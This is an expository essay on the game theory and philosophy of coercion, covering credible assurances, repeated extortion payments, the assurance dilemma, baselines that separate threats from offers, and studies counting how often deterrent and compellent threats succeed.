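In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that a demand that an enemy move back a mile carries the assurance that no demand for a second mile will follow. He thought this was hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping such assurances. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) take up this remark in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They suggest that the Cold War led scholars to neglect it because deterrence was the main concern and each superpower's inaction seemed to be assurance enough.

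Even in deterrence, a threatener's inaction doesn't always reassure its target. Schelling warned that a country able to disarm its enemy in a surprise attack might provoke the enemy to strike first, since the enemy could not count on being safe even if it behaved well. Past restraint is also weaker evidence if the threatener is growing stronger. Yoder points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a rising state may cooperate now only because others can still constrain it. The same growth makes its signals of resolve more believable, since it will be more willing to fight later.

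Yoder gives two further reasons why restraint is harder to signal than resolve. The available signals, such as giving up weapons, often endanger even a well-meaning state, so it may hesitate to send them. When a state does hold back, observers can't easily tell whether it has limited aims or just cares little about that issue.

### Paying someone to postpone a profitable threat

Shavell and Spier study a threatener who can't commit to punishing a victim who refuses to pay, or to sparing one who pays. She can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would leave her worse off, she gets no money, for the same reason that Alice's bare words were useless. The results are less obvious if she would gain from carrying it out.

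Suppose Alice wants money from Bob instead of wanting him to leave, and the campaign would now bring her a net gain of 18 by winning over some of his customers. It would still cost him 100. If he paid her between 18 and 100 to drop the campaign, both would be better off than if she ran it. But the campaign would still be worth 18 to her after he paid, so a single payment gives her no reason to drop it.

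Paying in instalments over a fixed period doesn't help either. Suppose she can run the campaign in any one of three months. Each month he decides how much to pay, and then she decides whether to run it. Backward induction starts with the last month:

- **Month 3.** Whatever Bob has paid, no more payments can follow, and the campaign is worth 18. Alice runs it. He can foresee this, so he pays nothing.
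- **Month 2.** If she waits, she will get no payment in month 3, only the campaign. If money a month from now is worth 90 percent as much to her as money today, waiting leaves her with 16.2 instead of 18. She runs the campaign now, and he again pays nothing.
- **Month 1.** The same comparison applies. He pays nothing and she runs the campaign at once.

The result would be the same with 300 months. Bob loses 100 so that Alice can gain 18, although he would gladly have paid her more than 18 to stop.

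The argument starts from the last month, so it doesn't apply if the arrangement has no last month. Shavell and Spier find that the victim may then make a stream of payments, which the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. The University of Helsinki lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) work through a version of this game. Let b be the threatener's gain from carrying out the threat, v the victim's loss, and δ the value today of one unit of money next month. The victim pays p every month, and if he ever pays less, the threatener carries out the threat.

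Bob would rather pay than suffer the campaign if the whole stream, worth p/(1 − δ), costs him no more than v. Alice would rather wait if the payments still to come, worth δp/(1 − δ), are at least as good as b. So the monthly payment must satisfy

(1 − δ)b/δ ≤ p ≤ (1 − δ)v.

With b at 18, v at 100 and δ at 0.9, Bob can keep her from running the campaign by paying between 2 and 10 a month. (The slides put the lower limit at (1 − δ)b, or 1.8, because they count the payment she has just received. That money is hers whatever she does next, so it can't hold her back.)

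This outcome depends on what Alice and Bob expect of each other. If Bob thinks Alice will run the campaign even if he pays, he won't pay, and if she expects no payments, she will run it, so that is also an equilibrium. But the stream of payments changes the effect of repeated demands. The owner of the twice-threatened painting lost by paying because the criminal came back, whereas Bob is safe only because Alice expects to come back for more payments.

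Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, apply this reasoning to war. A country that hands over its treasure in return for peace has nothing left to offer for continued peace. Medieval cities that made annual payments to stronger neighbours gave those neighbours a reason to leave them standing. But if each payment strengthens the aggressor, a weaker party that especially fears total defeat may find that no series of payments keeps it safe, and may do better to fight early. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that Louis XVI and Nicholas II resisted compromise with their opponents for this reason.

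They also find an exception to the rule that a threat earns nothing if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. She may still be able to extract payments if she can do harm in very small amounts, or take a visible step that carries a small risk of war. Suppose Bob misses a payment. Alice takes a small step that hurts her little, and he starts paying again because he expects her to take more. If she let the missed payment pass, he would conclude that she would never act, and would stop paying for good. But if she can do the harm only a limited number of times, the payments unravel from the end as before.

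### Why targets resist strong threateners

Some targets refuse demands even when they would lose far less by complying than by being punished. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this to the reputation a target loses when others see it give in. Suppose Alice demands 30 from Bob and threatens a campaign that would make him lose 100. If he thought this was her last demand, he would comply. But if he thinks complying would invite later demands worth 80, he would lose 110 by giving in, so he refuses.

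As with humiliation, Alice can offset this loss with a payment or by asking for less, but only if she knows how large the loss is. If she thinks his reputation is worth only 50 to him, she will expect him to pay the 30 and won't offer a concession. Sechser argues that militarily strong states are more likely to make this mistake, so their strength can make their threats less effective. He illustrates the argument with Finland, which rejected Soviet demands in 1939 and then fought a much stronger neighbour.

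Sechser argues that Bob refuses partly to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that Bob may expect Alice to keep making demands whatever he does. Giving in would then gain him nothing, so he might as well keep what he has. They cite later work by Sechser in which targets were more likely to resist challengers that were nearby, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances. Those findings fit both explanations. They are somewhat surprising if one considers only threats, since the same characteristics should make a challenger's threats more believable.

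A target doesn't always need an explicit assurance. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) models two states that can usually find some settlement both prefer to war. Threats help each state get a better deal among these settlements. Assurances are necessary only if the states would otherwise fight, either because they place too little value on intermediate settlements or because a concession would shift power between them.

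A believable promise to stop matters more when complying weakens the target's position for the next demand. If Bob pays 30 this month, he may be just as able to refuse next month. But when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications, as Pauly notes. It needed a believable assurance because it would be unable to defend itself if the assurance proved false. Germany also had more to gain from a false assurance, and within six months it had occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

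In Kydd and McManus's model, assurances are credible because leaders who publicly break them suffer politically at home. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this political damage is reliable enough to explain much.

### Does a stronger threat weaken the assurance?

If targets resist strong threateners because they expect them to return with more demands, a threatener who becomes more frightening may be less likely to get her way. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a government's threat more credible can make its promise to hold back less credible.

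Changing Alice's figures shows when this happens. Suppose the campaign costs her c, whether Bob has stayed or left. If c is positive and she has no deposit at stake, she won't run the campaign in either case, so Bob can believe her assurance but not her threat. If c is negative, she profits from the campaign and will run it in either case, so he can believe only her threat. She needs some further commitment to make both believable.

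A deposit can make her assurance believable if she forfeits the money by breaking either her threat or her promise. When the campaign would leave her worse off, as in the original example, the deposit supports the threat. When she would profit by 15 from the campaign, the threat needs no support, and a deposit above 15 makes the assurance believable. Myerson applies similar reasoning to states. A weak country has more trouble proving its resolve because any war is dangerous for it, while a powerful country has more trouble proving its restraint.

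So a threatener faces the dilemma when she makes the punishment less harmful or more attractive to herself. She can avoid it by making it expensive for her to back down and safe for the target to comply, as the deposit does. She can also avoid it if the punishment benefits her only while the target defies her, as in the earlier case where the campaign won Alice customers only while Bob was in the market.

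Pauly states the dilemma more broadly, and binding oneself to punish does often have this side effect in practice. In 2017 the United States Congress passed a law that limited the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A law like this makes it harder to back down, but it also makes it harder to reward compliance, much as Alice might not get her deposit back even if she kept her word.

Cebul and colleagues tested the trade-off in a March 2018 survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the government in a 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would challenge American forces in the East China Sea.

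The researchers randomly varied two facts. Either China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and China had either kept a 2020 agreement to divide other islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also said how firmly Washington should resist. The average effects, after adjusting for respondents' characteristics, were as follows:

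| | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in its assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **China is stronger** | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| **China kept its earlier agreement** | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Greater power made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, as the assurance dilemma predicts. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so greater power still made respondents in this experiment more willing to give in. Changes in that proportion would also favour compliance in Schelling's game, which gives equal weight to the chance that the threat is carried out and the chance that the assurance is kept.

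Respondents were on average about 13 percent less willing to resist a China that had kept its agreement with Vietnam. This reputation for restraint strengthened the assurance without measurably weakening the threat, which is good evidence that strengthening one does not always weaken the other.

Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could backfire where the threat is already credible and only the assurance is in doubt. In their experiment, the median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more believable. They think American threats are often already credible, but their experiment made the United States the target. It also relied on ordinary citizens reading about an imaginary crisis, and officials may think further ahead about what an opponent will demand next.

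### Losing control of the punishment

Pauly's book examines why targets fear being punished even after they give in, though such punishment is usually a waste of money. Some threateners never meant to stop. Japan, for example, went on negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of the target. When Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even if the crew came back safely, to discourage others from taking hostages.

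A sincere threatener may have several quarrels with the same target, so conceding on one may not end the punishment. South Africa faced sanctions for both apartheid and its nuclear program, and its leaders concluded that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief while apartheid continued. Schelling saw the same problem with his children, who would defy him if they saw he was "mad already". Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that the target can end some of the punishment by meeting only some of the demands.

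Someone other than the threatener may also be able to punish the target. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State, and agreed to let it withdraw. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder. They felt cheated by terms that protected their enemies, and they attacked the retreating columns. A threatener with allies therefore has to show the target that she can restrain them, for instance by buying them off or by keeping those likely to wreck a deal out of the negotiations.

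Compliance can give the threatener a new reason to punish, because a target that admits to one offence may reveal others. Iraq's admissions about its weapons programs in the 1990s consistently matched what it thought foreign governments already knew. Its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. On that view, he had no reason to let the inspectors in.

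The United States and Britain handled this problem better in Libya. They had infiltrated the network that sold Libya nuclear technology, and they privately shared intelligence from it with Muammar Qaddafi's government, so Libya knew that a confession would tell them little new. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003. Pauly argues that the invasion of Iraq that year had made him more anxious for assurances, and that the threat alone would not have been enough.

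In 2011, however, American and British air power helped to overthrow Gaddafi. An assurance can be believable enough to work and still prove worthless later. If other governments draw this lesson from Libya, the threateners' reputation for restraint will suffer. Iran still agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015, though.

### Hostages, stages and guarantors

A threatener can make her promise to stop safer to accept by giving the target something to destroy if she breaks it. Schelling thought the old practice of exchanging hostages deserved serious study, along with related customs such as drinking wine from the same glass. He imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, which would leave little chance of an American nuclear attack there. The other side has to know how much the hostage matters, though, and a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may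 be unable to prove that he loves her.

A hostage protects only the side that holds it. Schelling cites John Collier's story "Wet Saturday", in which a man stumbles on a murder and has to convince the killer's family that he will keep quiet. They make him leave his fingerprints and other evidence against himself, so that he will be charged if anyone finds the body. He holds nothing that would stop them from betraying him, and they do. Schelling argues that the man should have insisted on evidence that incriminated the murderer too.

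If neither side has a suitable hostage, they can divide the exchange into stages. Suppose Bob sells in ten regions, each worth 6 to him, and Alice has ten damaging documents, each of which would cost him 10 if she published it. He leaves one region, she gives him the only copy of one document, and they repeat this until nothing is left to exchange. If she ever keeps a document she owes him, he can stop, having given up one region worth 6 for nothing rather than a whole business worth 60. Myerson likewise recommends starting with small rewards for small steps, which give each side some evidence before the larger ones.

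Staging works less well if everyone knows which step is last and one side is sure to gain by cheating on it. The parties can then reason backward from that step, as Alice and Bob did over three months. They can reduce the temptation to cheat by making the last step small, or avoid it by arranging later dealings that a breach would spoil.

An outside enforcer can protect the last step too, if it can detect and punish a breach. Alice could make a second deposit that goes to Bob if she runs the campaign after he has left. Bob could be trusted to claim it, so her promise doesn't need the incorruptible third party that her threat requires. Criminals have found such enforcers too. Schelling mentions an account of racketeers who used explosions to punish members of a garment-trade cartel for cutting their prices.

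States have fewer ways to make a promise believable. In 2023 Iran agreed to release five American detainees in exchange for access to $6 billion of its own frozen oil revenue, with Qatar overseeing the money. The detainees went home and the money reached Qatar. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the funds again. Iran had already released the detainees, and Qatar, which was supposed to guarantee the American promise, was open to American pressure.

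Myerson thinks states can rely partly on independent observers, neither controlled by the threatener nor hostile to it, to say publicly whether it has kept its word. This helps only if the threatener values its reputation with them. He also expects elected leaders to neglect assurances because voters tend to trust their own government and overlook how little its adversaries trust it. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that American administrations have published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

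## How the baseline decides what counts as a threat

A supplier tells a shopkeeper, "Pay me 100 a month or I will stop supplying you." The goods are worth 150 a month to the shopkeeper, so he ends up with 50 if he pays and nothing if he refuses. Whether this is a threat depends on what he was already entitled to, even though his choice between 50 and nothing stays the same. If he has already paid for the year, it is a threat, because refusing leaves him 150 a month short of what the supplier owes him. If the supplier has only been sending free samples for a trial month, it is an ordinary offer to sell.

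A threat involves a harm and a promise involves a benefit, and both are measured against a baseline, the situation they are compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a way to make this comparison. Every conditional proposal has two halves, such as a robber's "if you keep your money I will hurt you, and if you hand it over I won't". The proposal is a threat if the half the recipient likes less would leave him below the baseline, and an offer if it wouldn't. People normally keep their money without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent won't provide a holiday without payment, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer. Even "your money or your life" could be an offer if it came from a company selling a life-saving drug.

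### Nozick's two baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in his essay "Coercion" (1969). His baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two generally agree, but Nozick found cases in which they differ.

In the best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every day, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. In another, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says the addict must now also do something unpleasant to get it.

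| | What usually happens | What ought to happen | Which the recipient prefers | Nozick's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slave** | He gets a beating, so this is an offer | Nobody beats him, so this is a threat | What ought to happen | Threat |
| **Addict** | He gets the drug for $20, so this is a threat | He gets no drug, so this is an offer | What usually happens | Threat |

When the baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. People generally prefer the baseline that is better for them, so in effect he counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient below at least one of them.

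Judging proposals against what usually happens makes threats very common. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a shop that raises its prices leaves customers worse off than usual, yet it has only made them a worse offer. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, agrees, at least when customers can get a better price elsewhere. Michael Gorr wanted to go further than Nozick and let the recipient's preferences decide every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would be coercing them.

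Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses the moral baseline. Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate his rights. The threat coerces him only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account handles the price rise and the electricity bill but fits some other cases badly. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Many people would call this coercion, as they would if a robber said something similar, even though the officer is acting legitimately.

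Zimmerman thinks the moral baseline reverses the order of explanation. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether low wage offers coerce workers, and both sides have understood the dispute to be about freedom. If people had to settle who has a right to what before they could call anything coercive, they would decide the dispute before considering freedom at all.

Zimmerman therefore keeps the usual course of events as the baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. He considers it coercive because the owner actively prevents the slave from starting in a position the slave would much prefer, that of not being a slave. Zimmerman tests this condition with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and offers him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. The other reaches the man on the beach before the kidnapper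 returns and makes the same offer. Zimmerman holds that both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly verbal, since the kidnapping seems to coerce the victim and the job offer merely takes advantage of that. Zimmerman says he is unsure about a harder pair of cases. In one, a thief steals a man's car and offers to return it if he does an unpleasant task. In the other, the man had stolen the car himself, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes him the same offer. The only important difference is who has a right to the car, so anyone who thinks that only the thief is coercing him is relying on a moral baseline.

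### When both sides claim the status quo

The distinction between deterrence and compellence also depends on a baseline. Deterrence preserves the status quo and compellence changes it, so people who disagree about what the status quo is will disagree about whether a threat deters or compels. Wording alone doesn't settle the question. Alice's demand that Bob stop selling keeps what Schelling called the character of compellence, even if she phrases it as a deterrent threat against each future month of sales.

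Territorial disputes are more confusing because each side can claim to be the defender. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, describes the same problem in the Cuban missile crisis. The American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

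Tony Pfaff argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that deterring any challenge to the status quo in effect compels others to accept it. His account of the crisis before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how easily the label can change from deterrence to compellence. He first describes Russia as trying to deter closer ties between Ukraine and Western Europe, and later as failing to compel Ukraine and the NATO countries to limit their ties.

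Disputes like these mix the question of who holds something now with the question of who is entitled to it, much as Nozick's baseline mixed what usually happens with what ought to happen. Possession affects who has to act. Suppose two governments claim an empty island. Each can threaten to fight if the other lands, and both threats are deterrent. Once one government has put troops ashore, it can wait, and the other has to get them to leave, even if its legal claim is better. Once the missiles were in Cuba, Kennedy had to make the next move, whichever government was right about the default.

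Beliefs about entitlement affect how much each side will risk, partly through loss aversion, and where it expects the other side's demands to stop. A government can try to change these beliefs by argument, but succeeding would not by itself remove the troops.

### Would the threatener do it anyway?

Another approach is to consider the threatener's reasons instead of the target's situation. If she would not do the harm knowing that the target would never give in, the harm is only leverage. Alice's original campaign is leverage because it costs her 10 and she would have no reason to run it against a rival who was sure to stay. In the version where it earns her a net 5 while Bob is in the market, she would run it anyway, so she is giving him what Schelling called a warning.

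Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, bases a theory of coercion in American law on a similar test. He calls a threat contrived if the threatener would not have done the harm had she been unable to threaten it. His main example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which pressed the states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Congress threatened to withhold both new money for the expansion and the states' existing Medicaid funding. The Supreme Court allowed the first threat and struck down the second.

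Elhauge explains the difference by how Congress ranked the outcomes, since it could legally have withheld either sum. Congress preferred the expansion to the existing program, and the existing program to no program at all. Without the power to threaten, it would have continued the existing funding, so the threat to cut that funding was contrived. But it would still have withheld the new money from states that refused to expand.

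He defends the distinction by asking what would happen if the law banned each kind of statement. If Alice could not mention a campaign that wins her 5, she would run it, and Bob would end up with −40 when he could have left with 0. If she could not threaten the campaign that costs her 10, she would not run it, and Bob would keep his 60.

The test gives different results before and after Alice lodges her deposit. Once she has lodged it, she would run the campaign even against a rival who was sure to stay. But she would not have lodged it unless she hoped to influence him. Elhauge therefore counts a threat as contrived if the threatener would not have taken the steps that made it credible if she had been unable to threaten, even when the threat is not a bluff.

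The baseline also depends on who is known never to give in. If Bob is stubborn but Alice has four other rivals, she may still run the campaign against him to frighten them. Asking only about Bob would therefore make the campaign look like something she would do anyway. Elhauge's version avoids this mistake because in a world without threats, Alice could not use Bob's punishment to influence the others either.

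Under the test, the slave owner's proposal is oddly not leverage, because he would have beaten the slave anyway. Elhauge can accept this result because he applies the test only to acts that are otherwise lawful, and the law can condemn other threats without the test.

The target may also be unable to find out what the threatener would have done otherwise. Zimmerman describes two prosecutors who each charge a defendant with drug trafficking and then offer the same plea bargain. One has a strong case and would have brought the charge anyway, while the other has a weak case and brings it only to frighten the defendant into a deal.

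Motives can also be mixed. A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), sets out versions of Nozick's example of an employer who says he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. In the disputed version, he would prefer to close if they did, but he tells them so in order to influence the vote. By the leverage test this is a warning, because he is using only the announcement, not the closure, to influence the workers.

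### The campaign and a strike

Suppose Alice's advertisements are truthful and she has never run such a campaign before. Suppose also that some workers earn 100 a day and threaten to strike for more. During a strike they would get 30 a day from their union. If their employer were sure never to give in, they would do better to keep working, so the strike is leverage. If another firm would pay them 105, they would leave anyway. The tests then give these answers:

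| | What usually happens | What ought to happen | Would they do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful campaign that costs Alice 10** | Threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| **Truthful campaign that wins her 5** | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| **Profitable lies she tells about every rival, which she offers not to tell about Bob** | Not a threat | Threat | Not a threat |
| **Strike after the contract has expired** | Threat | Not a threat | Threat |
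| **Walkout to better-paid jobs after the contract has expired** | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| **Strike in breach of contract** | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The tests all give the same answer only for the strike in breach of contract. The answers for the test of what usually happens are based on past conduct. If Bob instead predicts Alice's behaviour from her profits, he should expect her to run the campaign that earns her 5, and this test gives the same answer as the leverage test.

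The moral answers assume that firms may advertise truthfully and that workers without a contract may stop work. But Kiener notes that some philosophers also count a threat as illegitimate if it makes improper use of a legitimate act, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime. On that view, Alice's campaign could be a threat even though it is truthful.

The two sides in a strike can also choose different baselines. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* mentions a firefighters' strike in which the city and the union accuse each other of endangering the public. In the Alignment Forum post's example of a pay cut, the union treats the company's long record of decent pay as the default. Management replies that the default is a profitable company, and that pay should fall because the industry is declining.

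### Extortion and hard bargaining

The leverage test alone cannot distinguish extortion from trade, because ordinary haggling uses leverage too. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a car that is worth 120 to the buyer, but says she will walk away unless he pays 100. If she knew he would never pay more than 60, she would sell at 60. Her threat to walk away is therefore leverage, but if she does walk away, he is no worse off than if he had never met her.

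The Alignment Forum post adds conditions that exclude this case. The victim must do worse than the default if he gives in, and also if he resists and the extorter carries out the threat. Giving in must be the extorter's best outcome, and carrying out the threat must leave her worse off than either the default or dropping the matter. Alice's original campaign meets all of these conditions if the default is that she leaves Bob alone with his 60:

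| | Carrying it out leaves the target worse off than if left alone | Carrying it out leaves him no worse off than if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Only leverage** | Extortion: the campaign that costs Alice 10 | Hard bargaining: the seller who would accept 60 |
| **Would do it anyway** | Warning: the campaign that wins her 5 | Ordinary trade: a seller who would rather keep the car than take less than 100 |

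But the default is still open to dispute. Suppose Bob had agreed to stay out of the market and entered anyway. If the default is that he keeps his word, his default payoff is 0, the same as he gets by leaving now. Alice is then enforcing an agreement, and her threat no longer counts as extortion under the post's conditions, even though every payoff from here on is unchanged.

How a strike looks also depends on what counts as leaving the employer alone. If the baseline is a factory running normally, the strike hurts him and looks like extortion. If the baseline is never having hired these workers, he may be no worse off, and the strike looks like hard bargaining. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a later post, likewise uses the default to separate threats to hurt someone from threats to wreck a deal.

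### Which differences survive a change of description

Whether a speaker bears the greater cost when a demand succeeds or when it fails depends on which outcome triggers the more expensive of his two responses, not on whether the demand is called a threat or a promise. Suppose the goods cost the supplier 30 a month to deliver. He spends the 30 if the shopkeeper pays and saves it if the shopkeeper refuses. His expense therefore comes when the demand succeeds, as it usually does with a promise, even if the shopkeeper had a right to the goods and the demand was a threat. Alice, by contrast, pays for her campaign only if her demand fails.

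The same comparison shows which actions need a commitment. Leaving aside reputation and legal penalties, the supplier needs no deposit to convince people he will stop delivering, since stopping saves him money, but he may need one to convince them he will deliver once they have paid. Alice has to commit herself to running the campaign.

In deterrence and compellence, describing the situation differently also does not change the problems of timing and of who must act first, because these depend on what will happen if nobody acts. But a new description can change the target's behaviour if he believes it, because loss aversion and humiliation depend on what he thinks he had before and what he thinks giving in would mean.

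Whether Bob gains from being known to refuse also depends on the payoffs. Refusing protects him when Alice threatens a campaign that would leave her 10 worse off. The same rule would hurt him if he also applied it to her promises, or to a warning about a campaign that would leave her 5 better off. In hard bargaining, a car buyer known never to pay more than 70 may save 30, but he gets no car if the seller is just as stubborn. Refusing threats therefore helps Bob only if he can tell which kind of proposal he is facing.

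## What the historical record shows

Studies that count threats between states mostly support the view that compellence is harder than deterrence. In the largest collection of compellent threats, 41 percent of targets complied in full, while deterrent threats on the best-known list succeeded 59 percent of the time. But the two collections were compiled under different rules for what to include and what to call a success, and critics who re-examined the deterrence cases found almost no successes.

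### The main counts

In an early direct comparison of deterrence and compellence, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 1986, Petersen collected 58 episodes of compellence between 1848 and 1973, along with cases of deterrence, and found that deterrent threats were more likely to succeed. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, gives two reasons to distrust this result. Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat, which exaggerates how often compellence fails, because many wars begin without any demand. For example, he listed Egypt and Syria as having threatened and failed in 1973, although they demanded nothing before their surprise attack on Israel. He also counted as compellence cases in which states simply took what they wanted and hoped others would accept it.

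Sechser's data set contains 210 compellent threats from November 1918 to 2001. He includes a case only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened to use force. He leaves out China's 1950 warning to American forces to stay out of North Korea, because they had not yet entered it. He also leaves out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists.

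If a state has already seized an island and tells its rival to drop its claim, one count of compellent threats treats the demand as deterrence, because the rival can comply by doing nothing. The count therefore excludes both sides' warnings from 1996, when Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the same island. With this rule, researchers can classify a threat without deciding which state has the better claim.

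By his count, the target met the main substance of the demands in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4 percent. Neither partial compliance nor getting the same result by force counts as success. The United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but their threat counts as a failure because Iraq had refused to leave.

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) studied extended immediate deterrence, in which a defender threatens to fight an attacker that has threatened a weaker state. It is "extended" because the threat protects another country, and "immediate" because it responds to a specific challenge. Their first list had 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. A revised list had 58 cases, and deterrence succeeded in 34 of them.

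They counted a case as a success if the attacker neither used large-scale force nor won substantial concessions by threatening it. In the later version, they set the threshold for large-scale force at about 200 deaths. Danilovic, using different data on extended deterrence among great powers, found a success rate of 50 percent.

Sechser notes that both deterrence figures are higher than his 41 percent, but calls the conclusion tentative. The deterrence studies also cover only threats made on behalf of others. A threat to defend one's own territory is presumably easier to believe, so the rate for deterrence in general could be higher.

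### Which threats count

Researchers have classified the Cuban missile crisis in at least four ways. Petersen listed it as failed compellence by the Soviet Union, which had tried to change the situation by building missile sites. Sechser objects that the Soviet Union made no compellent threat, and instead counts the American demand to remove the missiles as one. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, point out that the Soviet Union placed the missiles partly to deter an American invasion of Cuba. Huth and Russett (1990), replying to Lebow and Stein in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, explain that they omitted the crisis because they were studying attempts to deter military attacks, not the placing of missiles.

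Lebow and Stein reviewed Huth and Russett's cases and accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at deterrence, of which at most two succeeded. The two pairs of researchers agreed on what deterrence means but disagreed about how to tell whether the potential attacker had seriously meant to attack. If the attacker hadn't, the defender's threat had nothing to prevent, and counting the peaceful outcome as a success would make deterrence look more effective than it was.

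Huth and Russett relied on behaviour, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted evidence of leaders' intentions from documents and historians' work. Lebow and Stein cite historians who saw Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 as purely diplomatic. Huth and Russett cite British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements that March, which were consistent with a possible attack.

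Researchers who judge intent from behaviour may mistake a bluff for a planned attack, because troops can move for many reasons. Those who rely on documents often find them missing, and if they know that no attack came, they may too readily conclude that nobody planned one. Huth and Russett wanted rules that a researcher could apply without knowing the outcome, and complained that Lebow and Stein had not supplied any.

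Lebow and Stein also reclassified eight of the cases as compellence by the defending side, and judged five of those successful. If one accepts all their judgments, compellence worked in five of eight cases and deterrence in at most two of ten, which reverses the usual ranking. This is weak evidence that compellence is easier, because the eight cases come from lists compiled to study deterrence. Huth and Russett also dispute several of the eight. For example, Lebow and Stein say the United States compelled the Soviet Union to restrain its allies in Laos in 1961, but Huth and Russett reply that Washington made no military threat against the Soviet Union.

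Still, it would not take many changes to close the gap between 59 and 41 percent. It would disappear if 10 of Huth and Russett's 34 successes were really failures, or if 17 were not cases of deterrence.

The compellence figure depends on definitions too. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, use Sechser's data but count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener used no force. By this standard, just over 30 percent of the threats succeeded. For example, the 2011 article counts the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a success, but the book counts it as a failure because the Czechoslovak government complied only after minor fighting. The introduction to Pauly's book on coercion, *When Do Threats Work?*, similarly gives success rates for American threats of 18, 29 and 31 percent, depending on how one counts.

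| Study | What counts as success | Period | Cases | Success rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| **Petersen, compellence** | Target gives way | 1848–1973 | 58 episodes | Lower than for deterrence | Treats every war as a failed compellent threat |
| **Sechser, compellence** | Target meets the main demands | 1918–2001 | 210 episodes | 41% | Omits unspoken and wartime demands |
| **Sechser and Fuhrmann, compellence** | Target meets every demand without any use of force | 1918–2001 | 242 pairs of states | Just over 30% | Treats a compromise as a failure |
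| **Huth and Russett, deterrence** | No large attack and no major concession | 1900–1980 in the first version | 58 in the revised version | 59% | May include attackers who were bluffing |
| **Lebow and Stein, deterrence** | Attacker had serious plans and the threat stopped them | Same cases, recoded | 10 | At most 20% | No fixed rule for judging intentions |

Compromises are hard to classify in any of these counts. Suppose a defender threatens war to protect a small ally, but also makes the ally give up a province, and the attacker accepts. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that the defender's threat may have saved the rest of the country, which could count as a success, but the attacker also gained territory by threatening force. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure in a data set covering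 1895 to 1985.

### Threats that leave no record

Even with a perfect coding rule, researchers can code only events that happened. The most effective deterrence leaves no events to code, because nobody makes a challenge. Political scientists call this general deterrence, and it had already failed in every case on Huth and Russett's list.

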